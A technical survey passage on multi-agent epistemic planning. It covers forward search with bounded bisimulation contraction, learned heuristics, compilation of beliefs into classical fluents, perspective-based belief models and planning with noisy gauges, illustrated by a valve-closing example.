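Two sensible preconditions would change that. Anne must believe what she announces, and she must believe the valve is unlocked before she turns it. Both preconditions have depth 1. Bolander and colleagues prove that adding public announcements of depth 1 to actions about fluents is enough to make plan existence undecidable.

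A domain can belong to several classes and only the easiest one matters, so the modeller should then check whether the actions are separable. In an example from the survey, Anne and Bill have consecutive numbers between 0 and 6, hers even and his odd. They may say only whether they know each other's number. These announcements have depth 1, so by the first table the domain belongs to an undecidable class. But they are all public and can only delete worlds from the initial six, so only finitely many states can be reached. If Anne has 2 and Bill has 1, "Anne doesn't know" leaves four worlds and "Bill knows" then leaves two, in both of which each knows the other's number.

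If no easier class fits, the modeller can limit the length of the plan, the depth of belief the search tracks, or the beliefs agents can have. An answer of "no" then means only that no plan exists within those limits.

Worst-case results describe the hardest tasks in a class, which may be very different from the task at hand. For example, turning the valve in front of Bob would still solve Anne's problem in one step even if someone added all of Achilleos's tile actions to her domain. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, yet planners such as Fast-Forward handle many large tasks by first solving an easier version in which no action makes a fluent false. Conversely, a decidable problem whose only known bound is a tower of three exponentials may take too long to solve in practice. To find out whether a planner is fast enough, a builder has to run it on tasks of the intended kind and size.

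## Searching over full epistemic states

The most direct epistemic planner applies every available action to the initial state, then to each resulting state, until it reaches one where the goal holds. It does not restrict what agents can believe, so its builder has to limit both the number of states and the number of worlds in each.

### The search loop

A forward search keeps a queue of states, which at first holds only the initial one. It checks whether the goal already holds there, then repeats these steps:

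1. Take the next state from the queue.
2. For each action that is possible there, compute the product update.
3. Shrink each result by deleting the worlds that no chain of links reaches from the actual world and merging worlds that match.
4. Discard the result if the search has already reached the same state.
5. If the goal holds, return the actions that led there.
6. Otherwise, add the new state to the queue.

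Breadth-first search takes the oldest state in the queue, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Heuristic search takes the state estimated to be closest to the goal.

Suppose Bob is in the next room when the valve problem starts. Anne can read the exact gauge, turn the valve, or call Bob in to watch, an action both of them notice. Breadth-first search then goes as follows.

| Actions so far | Worlds | Result |
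|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | goal fails |
| call | 2 | new state |
| read | 3 | new state, but Bob doesn't believe that Anne is sure |
| turn | 3 | new state, but Bob doesn't believe that Anne is sure |
| call, call | 2 | same state as "call" |
| call, read | 2 | new state, but the valve is still open |
| call, turn | 1 | goal holds |

The test for repeated states depends on the shrinking step. If Anne turns the valve twice while Bob is away, the second update produces six worlds. Only three of them are reachable, and they form the same state that one turn produces. A planner that kept all six would treat every further turn as producing a new state.

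### Merging worlds that no formula can tell apart

Two worlds match if they are bisimilar, which means that:

- the same fluents are true in both;
- for each agent, every world that the agent's links reach from one is bisimilar to a world that they reach from the other, and vice versa.

This definition refers to itself, so a program finds the answer in steps, using a method called partition refinement. It first groups worlds by their fluents, then repeatedly splits any group whose members have links to different groups, until no more groups split.

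In the original valve case, Anne's unseen turn produced these four worlds:

| World | Valve | Anne's links lead to | Bob's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (actual) | closed | t1, t2 | n1, n2 |
| t2 | closed | t1, t2 | n1, n2 |
| n1 | open | n1, n2 | n1, n2 |
| n2 | closed | n1, n2 | n1, n2 |

Grouping the worlds by their fluents gives {t1, t2, n2} and {n1}. Anne has a link to the open world n1 from n2 but not from t1 or t2, so n2 splits off. Each agent's links from t1 and t2 lead to the same groups, so nothing more splits. Merging t1 and t2 gives the bisimulation contraction, which has three worlds.

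A planner can safely merge bisimilar states because two finite states are bisimilar exactly when the same formulas are true in both, and the product update preserves bisimilarity. The same formulas will therefore remain true in both states after any sequence of actions applied to both.

To recognise a repeated state, the planner could test the new state for bisimilarity with every earlier one. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a method from Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) that takes less computation. It names the merged worlds in a fixed order, so bisimilar states have identical contractions and the planner only has to look up each state's contraction in a table.

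### Keeping beliefs only to a fixed depth

Suppose that after Anne's unseen turn, Bob secretly reads the exact gauge. Each of them now knows that the valve is closed and believes that the other doesn't. The state has five worlds:

| World | Valve | Anne's links lead to | Bob's links lead to | Links from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | closed | b | c | 0 |
| b | closed | b | d, e | 1 |
| c | closed | d, e | c | 1 |
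| d | open | d, e | d, e | 2 |
| e | closed | d, e | d, e | 2 |

No two of these worlds are bisimilar. The valve is closed in four of them, but in *a* both agents are sure of this, in *b* only Anne is, in *c* only Bob is, and in *e* neither is.

A planner that needs only formulas up to depth b can remove more worlds. Evaluating such a formula means following at most b links from the actual world, so only formulas up to depth b − d matter at a world d links away. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) uses this to replace one world with another. A world x can replace a world y if x is no further from the actual world than y and the two agree on every formula that matters at y. The planner then redirects y's incoming links to x and deletes y.

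With depth b = 2, only the fluents matter at world e, so any of the other closed worlds can replace it, and four worlds remain. With depth b = 1, only the fluents matter at worlds b and c, so world a replaces both, and worlds d and e can't be reached. This leaves a single closed world whose links all lead back to itself. An older method merges two worlds only if they agree to the full depth b, wherever they are, so with depth b = 2 it would keep all five.

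Bolander and Burigana prove that their contraction gives the smallest state that preserves every formula up to depth b. In one of their examples, the older method keeps a chain of k worlds and theirs reduces it to one world. The difference in size can be exponential.

A contracted state gives wrong answers about deeper formulas. In the one-world state for b = 1, Bob believes that Anne is sure the valve is closed, so the valve goal holds. In the full state he believes the opposite. A planner must therefore track the formula depth up to which its current state is still reliable.

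### The depth-bounded planner

Bolander and colleagues built a planner around this contraction, but first they had to remove an arbitrary choice. At depth b = 2, the planner may replace world e with world a, b or c, and different choices give different-looking states. Their *canonical* contraction chooses by a fixed order on descriptions of the worlds, so any two states that agree up to depth b have the same contraction.

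The planner starts with b equal to the depth of the goal and searches breadth-first. If it fails, it raises b by one and searches again. Each state carries a *reliable depth*, which starts at b:

- As long as no contraction has lost information, the reliable depth stays at b.
- After a loss, each action lowers it by the depth of the beliefs in that action's preconditions and postconditions.
- The planner skips any action that mentions beliefs deeper than the reliable depth.
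- It abandons a state whose reliable depth is less than the depth of the goal.

The valve goal has depth 2, and the reading and turning actions mention only fluents, so b = 2 is enough for a plan of any length. If Anne also makes announcements, those actions have depth 1 because she must believe what she announces. With b = 3, the planner can use one announcement after a loss of information, but a second would reduce the reliable depth to 1, which is less than the goal needs.

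Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns is correct. They also prove that if a plan of at most u steps exists, the goal has depth o, and no action mentions beliefs deeper than c, then the search with b = cu + o finds a plan. For a plan of at most ten announcements of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, b = 12.

Raising b step by step should therefore find a plan whenever one exists, but only if the search checks for repeated states. The pseudocode for the tree-search version leaves out this check. Without it, the search at b = 2 can keep having Anne turn the valve forever, so it never fails and never moves on to b = 3.

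With the test, the search at each b must end, because only finitely many contracted states exist. For p fluents and a agents, the number N of possible states satisfies

```
N(0) = 2^p
N(h) = 2^(p + a × N(h − 1))
```

For one valve and two agents, this gives 2 states at depth 0, 32 at depth 1 and 2^65, or about 37 billion billion, at depth 2. The running time is at most a tower of b + 1 exponentials, although few of these states may arise in practice. Planning is tractable with fixed limits on the number of agents, the number of fluents, the depth of the goal, the depth of the actions and the length of the plan, but removing any one of these limits makes it intractable.

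In the 2024 experiments, the planner was consistently faster than breadth-first search with ordinary contraction on several standard problems. Both usually computed a similar number of states, so the speedup came mainly from smaller states.

The largest difference was in a domain that Bolander and colleagues designed to show the method's strength. One agent must turn on n switches, each watched by a different supervisor. When the agent turns on a switch, the other supervisors believe that nothing has happened. The goal is only that all the switches are on, so b = 0 is enough and every state shrinks to one world. With ordinary contraction, the states grow with each action.

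| Switches | Depth-bounded search | Ordinary contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | no plan within 30 minutes |

The tested version did not check for repeated states, so it treated each order of flipping the same switches as a separate case. Eight switches have only 2^8 = 256 combinations, so the check would have left very little to search.

The version that Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) published a year later includes an efficient check for repeated states. They implemented it in a planner called DAEDALUS and report that it outperformed the established planner EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks.

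### EFP, PG-EFP and the trouble with classical heuristics

EFP and PG-EFP are forward planners that Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) built for goals with common knowledge and beliefs nested to any depth. EFP searches breadth-first, while PG-EFP chooses its next state using a heuristic derived from an epistemic version of the planning graph used in classical planning. EFP 2.0 added contraction and the test for repeated states.

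The first layer of a classical planning graph contains the facts that are true now. Each later layer adds every fact that some action could make true, and removes nothing. If all the goals have appeared after four rounds of actions, the planner estimates that it needs four steps. It can also add up the numbers of the layers where each goal first appears.

This works less well with beliefs. A classical task has a fixed list of fluents, but even one valve and two agents give infinitely many belief formulas, so the builder has to choose which ones the graph tracks. A single sensor reading can also change any number of belief formulas.

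Because the graph never removes facts, it also gives poor estimates when a goal requires someone to remain ignorant. Suppose Anne wants to know the valve's position without Bob knowing that she knows. Bob is ignorant of this at the start, and the graph never removes that fact, so reading the gauge in front of him appears to achieve the goal in one step. The estimate is the same whether or not Bob is watching, so it doesn't guide the planner towards sending him away first.

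A simpler heuristic counts how many parts of the goal already hold. It gives no guidance if the goal is one deeply nested belief, which is false until the last action makes it true.

### Learning the distance to the goal

An epistemic state is a graph with labelled links, so a graph neural network can take it as input. The network represents each node by a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of linked nodes. Briglia and colleagues trained these networks to estimate how many actions separate a state from the nearest goal. They added the estimator to *deep*, a reimplementation of EFP.

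They generated the training data with the planner itself:

1. From the start of a training problem, the planner explores sequences of actions up to a fixed length. It takes actions in random order and skips some branches, because ten actions and a depth of 25 would allow 10^25 sequences.
2. It works backwards from every goal state it finds and labels each earlier state with its distance to the nearest one.
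3. It drops states from which it found no goal, and limits the share of examples at each distance so that short distances do not dominate.

One run can give tens of thousands of examples. The planner skips branches and may miss a shorter route, so a label can exceed the true distance.

The goal is part of the input graph, because otherwise the network would learn distances for only one goal. Each world's fluents are hashed into a single number. Hashing hides the similarity between worlds that differ in one fluent, but it worked slightly better than listing the fluents one by one. The network makes two rounds of updates, so information travels at most two links.

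The planner solved 49 of 79 problems when it always chose the state with the lowest estimate, and 75 when it added the number of actions already taken to the estimate before choosing.

The next table compares this version with breadth-first search on problems the network had not seen. Each domain had its own network, and the time limit was ten minutes per problem. The node counts are averages of the middle half of the results for problems that both methods solved.

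| Domain | Solved, learned | Solved, breadth-first | States expanded, learned | States expanded, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Collaboration and communication | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 |
| Coin in the box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 |
| Selective communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 |
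| SR | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 |

With the learned heuristic, the search expanded about a quarter as many states overall but took slightly longer, at 1.0 seconds against 0.9, because the network evaluated states one at a time. Briglia and colleagues expect evaluating states in batches to remove most of this overhead. The plans were also a little longer, averaging seven actions against six.

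Node counts can mislead, as they do in Grapevine, a domain where agents pass on secrets. The learned heuristic's node counts look good on the problems it solved, but it solved two fewer. Briglia and colleagues explain that few action sequences reach the goal in this domain, and that similar-looking states can need very different plans. In the assembly-line domain, the problems differ only in how deeply the goal nests beliefs, so the network had little to learn from.

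The advantage shrank when one network was used for every domain. A network trained on two domains and tested on all of them expanded 288 states, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, but took three times as long. It solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best of the older heuristics solved 62 and the worst solved 37. Because this lead is small and the older heuristics solved quite different sets of problems, running several heuristics side by side may work better.

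### The first competition

These planners used different test problems, computers and time limits, so their published results are little help in judging which is best. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition was meant to compare such planners on common problems. It was a track of the 2026 International Planning Competition and took place in Dublin at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning.

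A planner could read a task in EPDDL or in a simpler JSON form, where every action is already written out for particular agents and objects. The organisers' toolkit, *plank*, converts one into the other. It also includes a basic breadth-first planner and a validator that checks whether a plan works. Planners that don't use DEL could enter if they translated the tasks themselves.

The output was a list of action names, such as `[call, turn]`. A planner that found no plan had to write `null`. An empty list, `[]`, meant that the goal already held.

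The track had basic, intermediate and hard levels. According to the International Epistemic Planning Competition's *Call for Domains*, the organisers supplied the permitted types of action for the basic and intermediate levels, while each hard domain came with its own. Entrants submitted their source code before seeing the competition problems, so they could not tune their planners to them. The organisers ranked planners by the number of correct solutions, then by the range of problems they could handle, and finally by time and memory use.

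DEPTH, a heuristic search planner based on DEL, came second. Halim Djerroud developed it at UVSQ, a university in Versailles. UVSQ's announcement, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026), gives no scores and does not name the winner, so its rank alone doesn't show how DEPTH compares with EFP or DAEDALUS. The call for planners, Burigana's *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (2026), required every team to describe its planner in a paper of up to eight pages and to let the organisers publish the code.

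The competition did not test planning with error rates, because EPDDL has no probabilities. Each plan was also a fixed list of actions, so it could not include an instruction for Anne to turn the valve again if the gauge still showed "open". The experiments by Bolander and colleagues and by Briglia and colleagues did not involve probabilities either.

### Checking a plan and finding the fault

A validator should start from the initial state and apply the plan's actions in order, without a depth limit. It has to check that each action is possible when it is applied and that the goal holds at the end. It should not share the planner's code for contraction, since an error there could make both accept the same bad plan.

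The validator uses the same task description as the planner, so it cannot detect a mistake in the description, such as missing links for Bob. The builder should therefore print a few beliefs after each action and look for contradictions.

It also helps to write a plan by hand for a small case. The table shows how to use it.

| What happens | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The validator rejects the planner's plan | search | Turn off merging and the depth limit, then run the planner again |
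| The validator accepts a plan that makes no sense | model | Look for missing links and for preconditions that give information away |
| The planner finds nothing, but the validator accepts the handwritten plan | search | Allow more time, raise the depth limit, then turn off the test for repeated states |
| The validator rejects the handwritten plan | model | Find the first action after which someone's beliefs are not as intended |
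| The planner visits few states, but each has thousands of worlds | either | Check that contraction works, then look for events that lack a precondition |
| The planner visits many small states | search | Try another heuristic |

On small problems, a builder can also compare the planner with *plank*'s breadth-first search. If the planner is supposed to find shortest plans, both plans should have the same length. An answer of `null` is harder to check, because there is no plan to replay. If the reachable states are few enough, a plain search through all of them can confirm it. Otherwise, the builder can remove one part of the goal at a time. If Anne's planner succeeds once "Bob believes that she is sure" is removed, the builder can then check which actions Bob can observe.

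## Restricting beliefs so that ordinary planners can cope

Classical planners can handle problems with thousands of fluents. To use one for epistemic planning, a modeller can restrict what agents may believe so that a fixed list of fluents can represent every possible belief. Alternatively, the modeller can leave beliefs out of the state and have a program compute them from the physical facts.

### Turning beliefs into fluents

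*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) translates epistemic tasks into classical ones under two restrictions. Beliefs can be nested only to a maximum depth, and no belief can contain "or". Each allowed statement is a fact or its negation, preceded by a string of operators, each meaning that some agent believes what follows or considers it possible. The restrictions allow "Bob believes that Anne considers it possible that the valve is open" but not "Bob believes that valve A or valve B is open". Each allowed statement becomes a fluent.

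With p facts, such a statement can end in 2p ways, because each fact can be true or false. With n agents, there are 2n choices for each operator. The number of fluents up to depth d is therefore

```
2p × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)^d)
```

For 3 agents, 5 facts and depth 2, this gives 10 × (1 + 6 + 36) = 430 fluents. Depth 3 needs 2,590 and depth 5 needs 93,310. The compiler can reduce these numbers by merging neighbouring operators of the same agent, since "Anne believes that she believes it" adds nothing to "Anne believes it". The second operator then has four choices, and the total for depth 2 falls to 10 × (1 + 6 + 24) = 310. The published fluent counts match the formula without merging.

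The fluents describe one agent's view. If Anne is the planning agent, the fluent "closed" means she believes the valve is closed, and if neither "closed" nor "open" holds, she is unsure. The first two parts of the valve goal become one, because Anne cannot tell a closed valve from one she only believes is closed. The third part is the fluent "Bob believes that Anne believes it is closed".

A classical planner has no rules for belief, so the compiler writes them into the actions as extra effects. Suppose the modeller writes only that *turn* closes the valve, and that Bob notices if he is looking. The compiler then adds these rules:

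- When an action adds a statement, it removes the statement's negation.
- It also adds whatever follows from the new statement. If Bob believes that the valve is closed, he considers it possible that it is closed.
- When an action removes a statement, it also removes any statement that implies it.
- If Anne believes that Bob thinks he is looking, the action adds "Bob believes that the valve is closed" and "Bob believes that Anne believes it is closed".
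- If Anne is unsure whether the condition for an effect holds, she stops believing the opposite of that effect. If she doesn't know whether Bob was looking, she no longer believes that he missed the turn, but she doesn't conclude that he saw it.

If Anne knows that Bob is away, his fluents do not change, so he keeps his old belief that the valve is open.

Without "or", two consistent beliefs never combine to produce a third, so the compiler can work out the consequences of each statement separately. Muise and colleagues prove that the translated problem has a plan exactly when the restricted one does. The planning agent can also reason as someone else. To plan as Bob, it keeps only the statements that begin with "Bob believes" and deletes those words.

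*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that allows actions with several outcomes, as long as the planning agent sees at once which one occurred. For example, an exact gauge reading has the outcomes "open" and "closed", and the planner returns a policy that covers both. The policy can repeat an action until it works, so the method assumes that every outcome will occur if the agent tries often enough. Modellers can also mark facts that everyone always knows, such as the layout of a building, so that each needs only one fluent.

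### How far compilation goes

Muise and colleagues tested the later version on Corridor, in which agents walk between rooms and make true or false statements that agents in neighbouring rooms can also hear. Every plan they found had eight actions.

| Agents | Depth | Fluents | Compiling | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 s | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 s | 0.04 s |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.7 s | 0.68 s |
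| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 30 min | out of memory |

With seven agents at depth 5, even the compiler ran out of memory, but Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2. At low depth, the planner can find long plans quickly. In one rescue task, in which agents search cluttered rooms for survivors, it found a 73-action plan in 0.6 seconds, after 8.6 seconds of compiling.

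Compilation also benefits from progress in classical planning. On one problem from Grapevine, the domain where agents pass on secrets, a newer classical planner cut the search time from 216 seconds to 2.4, although its plan was five actions longer.

The compiled planner took less than 10 seconds on each of six Grapevine problems with four agents. EFP 2.0, which searches over full epistemic states, took between 39 seconds and 57 minutes on four of them and reached the one-hour limit on the other two. Part of this gap came from irrelevant fluents in the task descriptions. When the experimenters removed these by hand, EFP 2.0 solved the same four problems in 0.9, 0.7, 14 and 100 seconds, and was faster than the compiled planner on one of them.

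### Keeping "or"

Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner published another compilation at about the same time. It allows "or", but it covers only knowledge and assumes that everyone learns the effects of every action.

MEPK, a 2017 planner by Xiao Huang and colleagues, is less restrictive. It accepts arbitrary formulas about agents' beliefs, including false beliefs, and its plans are trees that branch on what agents observe. If Bob has heard that valve A or valve B is open and then finds A closed, MEPK can represent his conclusion that B is open.

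MEPK first rewrites every formula into a normal form, which can be exponentially longer than the original. Checking exactly whether one such formula follows from another would still take too long, so MEPK uses a stricter test that runs in polynomial time. This test can miss some consequences, so the planner may fail to find a plan that depends on them.

The modeller also has to write out who learns what from each action. Muise and colleagues' description of their smallest Grapevine problem has under 100 lines, while a partly automatic translation for MEPK has more than 12,000. Their planner solved the problem in less than a second, but MEPK ran out of memory within seconds. They call the comparison unfair because the translation spells out many inferences that MEPK could have made itself, but they found no shorter translation because those inferences are mixed with others that MEPK does not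 make.

### Recording only who sees what

Martin Cooper and colleagues' logic of observation needs far fewer fluents. Its basic statements are facts and statements about seeing, such as "Anne sees whether the valve is open" and "Bob sees whether Anne sees whether the valve is open". An agent knows a fact if it is true and the agent sees whether it is true. After Bob watches Anne read the exact gauge, both statements about seeing are true, so Bob knows that Anne knows the valve's position but doesn't know it himself.

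Actions can make each seeing statement true or false, like any other fluent, so a planner can treat the task as a classical one. The translation needs fluents only for statements that appear in the task, so the translated task is about as long as the original. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

For 3 agents, 5 facts and depth 2, there are 5 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 65 statements. Fifteen of them say that an agent sees what it sees, which is always true, so 50 fluents are enough. The compiled version needed 310 fluents because its agents can be wrong, so their beliefs must be recorded separately from the facts. Engesser and colleagues extend this kind of logic to false beliefs about single facts by recording true and mere beliefs.

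### Working out beliefs only when a formula asks

In *What you get is what you see*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019) replaced lists of seeing statements with a *perspective function* for each agent. This function takes the state of the world and returns the part the agent can see. It can be ordinary program code, such as code that calculates which objects lie within a security camera's angle of view.

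The planner's state contains only physical facts. To check the goal that Anne knows that Bob knows that the valve is open, the planner applies Anne's function to the state and Bob's function to the result, then checks whether "open" is still there. Each further level of nesting requires one more function call, and the planner computes only the beliefs that appear in a formula. For common knowledge, it keeps what everyone in the group sees and repeats this on the result until nothing more is removed, which takes at most as many rounds as there are variables. Hu and colleagues report that neither the depth of nesting nor the number of agents affected their planner's performance, whereas the 2015 compilation slowed down as both grew.

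The method fails on the case that Cooper and colleagues' logic handles. When Bob watches Anne read the gauge, his part of the state includes Anne at the gauge but not the valve's position. Applying Anne's function to his part cannot recover that position, so the planner wrongly concludes that Bob doesn't know that Anne knows it.

Hu (2025), in *Seen Is Believing*, gives a complete version that avoids this error. It fills in every possible value for whatever Bob cannot see and checks the formula in each case, which can take exponential time. The fast version uses three answers: true, false and unknown. It can answer "unknown" even when Bob should be certain. For example, if he cannot see the valve, it answers "unknown" for "the valve is open or closed", which must be true.

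### Believing what one last saw

Perspective functions cover only what agents see at the moment. In the *justified perspective* model, which Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky introduced in 2023, an agent also keeps believing what it last saw until it has evidence of a change. The planner works this out from the whole sequence of states so far. For each agent, variable and moment, it does the following:

1. It finds the last time the agent saw the variable. If there was none, the agent has no belief about it.
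2. It takes the value from that time. If it is working out what Anne thinks Bob believes, it uses Anne's version of events, which may have no value for that time. It then takes her most recent earlier value or, failing that, her next later one.
3. It drops the belief if the agent would now see the variable had its value stayed the same, but doesn't see it.

(The printed definition needs a correction in the first step. Read literally, it gives an agent that has never looked the variable's first known value. Hu's worked examples correctly give no value.)

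Suppose Anne and Bob can always see who is at the gauge, but only the person there can see the valve or notice it turning. Bob reads the gauge and steps away. Anne then reads it and, still standing there, turns the valve.

| | 0: start | 1: Bob reads | 2: Bob leaves | 3: Anne reads | 4: Anne turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | open | open | open | open | closed |
| Bob's belief | none | open | open | open | open |
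| Anne's belief | none | none | none | open | closed |
| What Bob thinks Anne believes | none | none | none | open | open |
| What Anne thinks Bob believes | none | none | none | open | open |

By time 4, Bob has not seen the valve since time 1, when it was open. He is not at the gauge, so he would not have seen any change, and he still believes the valve is open. He sees Anne at the gauge and assumes that she sees the valve open, as he remembers it. He therefore believes that she believes it is open, so the third part of the valve goal fails.

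The last row uses the later value from step 2. Anne saw Bob look at time 1 but had no value for the valve then. At time 3 she sees that it is open and assumes that Bob saw it open at time 1. This is a guess, since someone could have opened the valve in between. Hu accepts that no rule for filling such gaps suits every case.

The third step lets an agent learn from not seeing something. In Hu's example, agents *a* and *b* start in the first of three rooms, and each can see only the room it is in. When *b* moves to the second room, *a* drops its belief that *b* is in the first room, because it would see *b* if *b* were still there. In the complete version, *a* concludes that *b* is in the second or third room. The fast version cannot store an either-or belief, so it returns "unknown" even for the statement that *b* has left the first room.

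The fast version takes time that is polynomial for a given plan length and grows linearly with the depth of the formula. But the planner has to keep the history, because two plans can lead to the same physical state but leave the agents with different beliefs.

Hu's thesis tests the model on Corridor, Grapevine, rescue communication, a coin in a box and rotating cameras, and reports that it is more efficient and more expressive than existing planners. However, *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) describes the earlier planner's results as the best in most domains but not in Grapevine, where agents have many actions to choose from and a blind search has to try them all.

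### Beliefs of groups

The 2024 paper extends the model to groups. Suppose *a* looks into a box, sees the number 2 and steps away. Someone then lowers the number to 1, and *b* looks. Each saw the other look, so it is common belief that the number is below 3, although they never looked together and disagree about the number. To check this, the planner works out everyone's perspective, everyone's perspective on those perspectives, and so on until no new ones appear. The number of rounds has a proven exponential upper bound, but it never exceeded five in the tests.

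Pooling a group's beliefs is harder because its members may contradict one another. Hu and colleagues resolve contradictions by using the most recent observation of each variable. If *a* sees x = 1 and y = 2, *b* later sees y = 4, and *c* finally sees x = 5, the group believes that x = 5 and y = 4.

The experiments used breadth-first search on 17 goals in the number domain and in Grapevine with four agents. In the number domain, every goal took less than 0.3 seconds. One of these required *a* to believe that "the number is 2" was common belief, and *b* to believe the same of "the number is 1". The slowest goal, in Grapevine, required everyone to believe that everyone believed a secret, without this becoming common belief. Finding its six-action plan took 152 seconds. No other planner could solve problems with common or pooled belief, so there was nothing to compare the times with.

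### Quantities that change unseen

An agent that assumes nothing has changed since it last looked will be wrong about the water level in a tank that is filling. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2024) let agents extrapolate from what they have seen. The modeller states what kind of change each variable follows, such as a straight line or a sine wave, and the agents estimate its parameters from their observations.

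In one example, *a* announces a steadily rising number, which is 4 at time 1 and 6 at time 3. Agent *c* then leaves the room and correctly expects the number to be 10 at time 7. Agent *b* stays and hears *a* falsely announce 7 at time 6, so *b* expects 7.33 at time 7 but still works out that *c* expects 10.

Breadth-first search solved all nine test goals in a Grapevine domain with three agents and changing secrets, taking between 0.1 and 222 seconds for each and finding plans of up to seven actions. The goal that took longest required *c* to believe the right number while *a* believed that *c* had a wrong one.

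### A problem that each restriction rules out

| Method | What it gives up | A problem it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled beliefs | "or", and nesting beyond a fixed depth | Bob hears that one of two valves is open, finds A closed and concludes that B is open |
| Kominis and Geffner's compilation | false beliefs and unnoticed actions | Anne closes the valve while Bob is out, and he still thinks it is open |
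| MEPK | common knowledge of anything that can change | Anne has to make it common knowledge that an open valve is now closed |
| Seeing statements | false beliefs | Anne lies to Bob about the valve, and he believes her |
| Perspective functions | memory, and sets of possible worlds | in the muddy children puzzle, each silent round tells the children that more of them must be muddy |
| Justified perspectives | conclusions drawn from actions | Bob sees Anne turn the valve but cannot see its position, and infers that it is closed |
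| Predictive perspectives | unknown kinds of change | a tank leaks in a pattern that the modeller did not foresee |

A modeller can sometimes work around a restriction by hand. For example, a perspective function could let Bob "see" the valve whenever he sees Anne turn it, but this works only if Anne's attempts to turn it never fail.

### A gauge that is right 90 per cent of the time

None of these methods uses probabilities, so none can directly represent that Anne is 90 per cent sure. With compiled beliefs, an agent can only believe something, consider it possible or have no recorded attitude to it. In the justified perspective model, an agent believes that a variable has one particular value or has no belief about its value. If the modeller treats the dial's reading as the valve's state, Anne believes whatever the dial last showed, as she would under Ma and colleagues' ranking.

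Hu and colleagues' predictive model is a partial remedy, because the modeller can choose how agents combine past observations. In their example, *b* hears three true reports of a rising number and then a lie. A majority rule gives *b* the correct value, 12, whereas linear regression gives 20.24. For a stationary valve, the majority of five independent readings from Anne's gauge would be right 99 per cent of the time. But the model requires agents to believe what they currently see, so a wrong reading would still mislead her until she looked away. She would also be as certain when the readings split three to two as when all five matched.

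With compilation, a modeller can add Anne's degree of belief as a set of fluents, one for each level. If she starts with no opinion, her degree of belief that the valve is closed can take these values:

```
0.012    0.1    0.5    0.9    0.988
```

A reading of "closed" moves her one level to the right, and "open" moves her one to the left. The planner can stop at either end, where she is more than 95 per cent sure. Turning the valve takes her from 0.5 to 0.9, as before. A reading of "closed" then makes her sure, and "open" puts her back at 0.5, so she can turn the valve again. The compiled planner can find this loop because she sees each reading. It cannot calculate that 82 per cent of attempts succeed, and it would treat a gauge that was right 60 per cent of the time the same way unless the modeller changed the levels.

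Other sequences lead to values between the levels, such as the 0.82 that Anne reaches by reading "open" before she turns the valve. Rounding this down to 0.5 never overstates her confidence that the valve is closed, but the planner will require two readings of "closed" when one would be enough.

The levels do not solve the problem of representing what Bob believes. If he sees Anne read the gauge but does not see the result, he should believe that she is at one of two levels, and compiled beliefs cannot express that disjunction. MEPK could express it, but without the probability of each level. The modeller can avoid this by adding an action in which Anne tells Bob that she is sure, available only when she is at level 0.988. The plan is then to turn the valve and read the gauge until she is sure, and to tell him once she is.

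## Carrying out plans when agents act separately and actions fail

The plan to turn the valve and read the gauge until Anne is sure contains a loop, so its number of steps isn't known in advance. Any turn can fail and any reading can be wrong, so whether the plan counts as a solution depends on what a plan must guarantee under those conditions.

### Plan forms and success criteria

With a fixed sequence, the agent carries out a list of actions regardless of what it observes. With a branching policy, the agent chooses each action based on its observations so far and stops after a limited number of steps. A controller with loops can return to an earlier step, so a short controller can describe runs of any length.

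Success can mean several things:

- *Success with certainty*: every course of events that the model allows reaches the goal. Planners call such a plan strong.
- *Success with probability at least p*: the courses of events that reach the goal have a total probability of at least p.
- *Eventual success*: the probability of having reached the goal within n steps approaches 1 as n grows.

A weak plan guarantees less than any of these, since it only has to reach the goal in one possible course of events. *Conditional Epistemic Planning* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2012) gives a language of branching plans for DEL and a way to verify both strong and weak plans.

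Suppose Anne has just read "open" on her gauge and believes to degree 0.9 that the valve is open. As before, her gauge is right 90 per cent of the time, a turn closes an open valve 80 per cent of the time, and "sure" means a degree of belief of at least 0.95. Failures are independent.

| Plan | Chance that Anne ends up sure it is closed | Chance that the valve ends up closed |
|---|---|---|
| turn | 0 | 0.82 |
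| turn, turn | 1 | 0.964 |
| turn, read | 0.756 | 0.82 |
| turn, read, and on "open" turn and read once more | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| turn and read until the gauge shows "closed" | approaches 1 | 0.978 |

Two turns are certain to make Anne sure that the valve is closed, although they close it with a probability of only 0.964. Anyone writing a goal for a noisy domain therefore has to specify whether it concerns the valve or Anne's belief about the valve.

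### The valve plan as a loop

The last plan in the table goes through these rounds:

| Round | Chance of stopping in this round | Chance of having stopped by now | Anne's belief in "closed" if she stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
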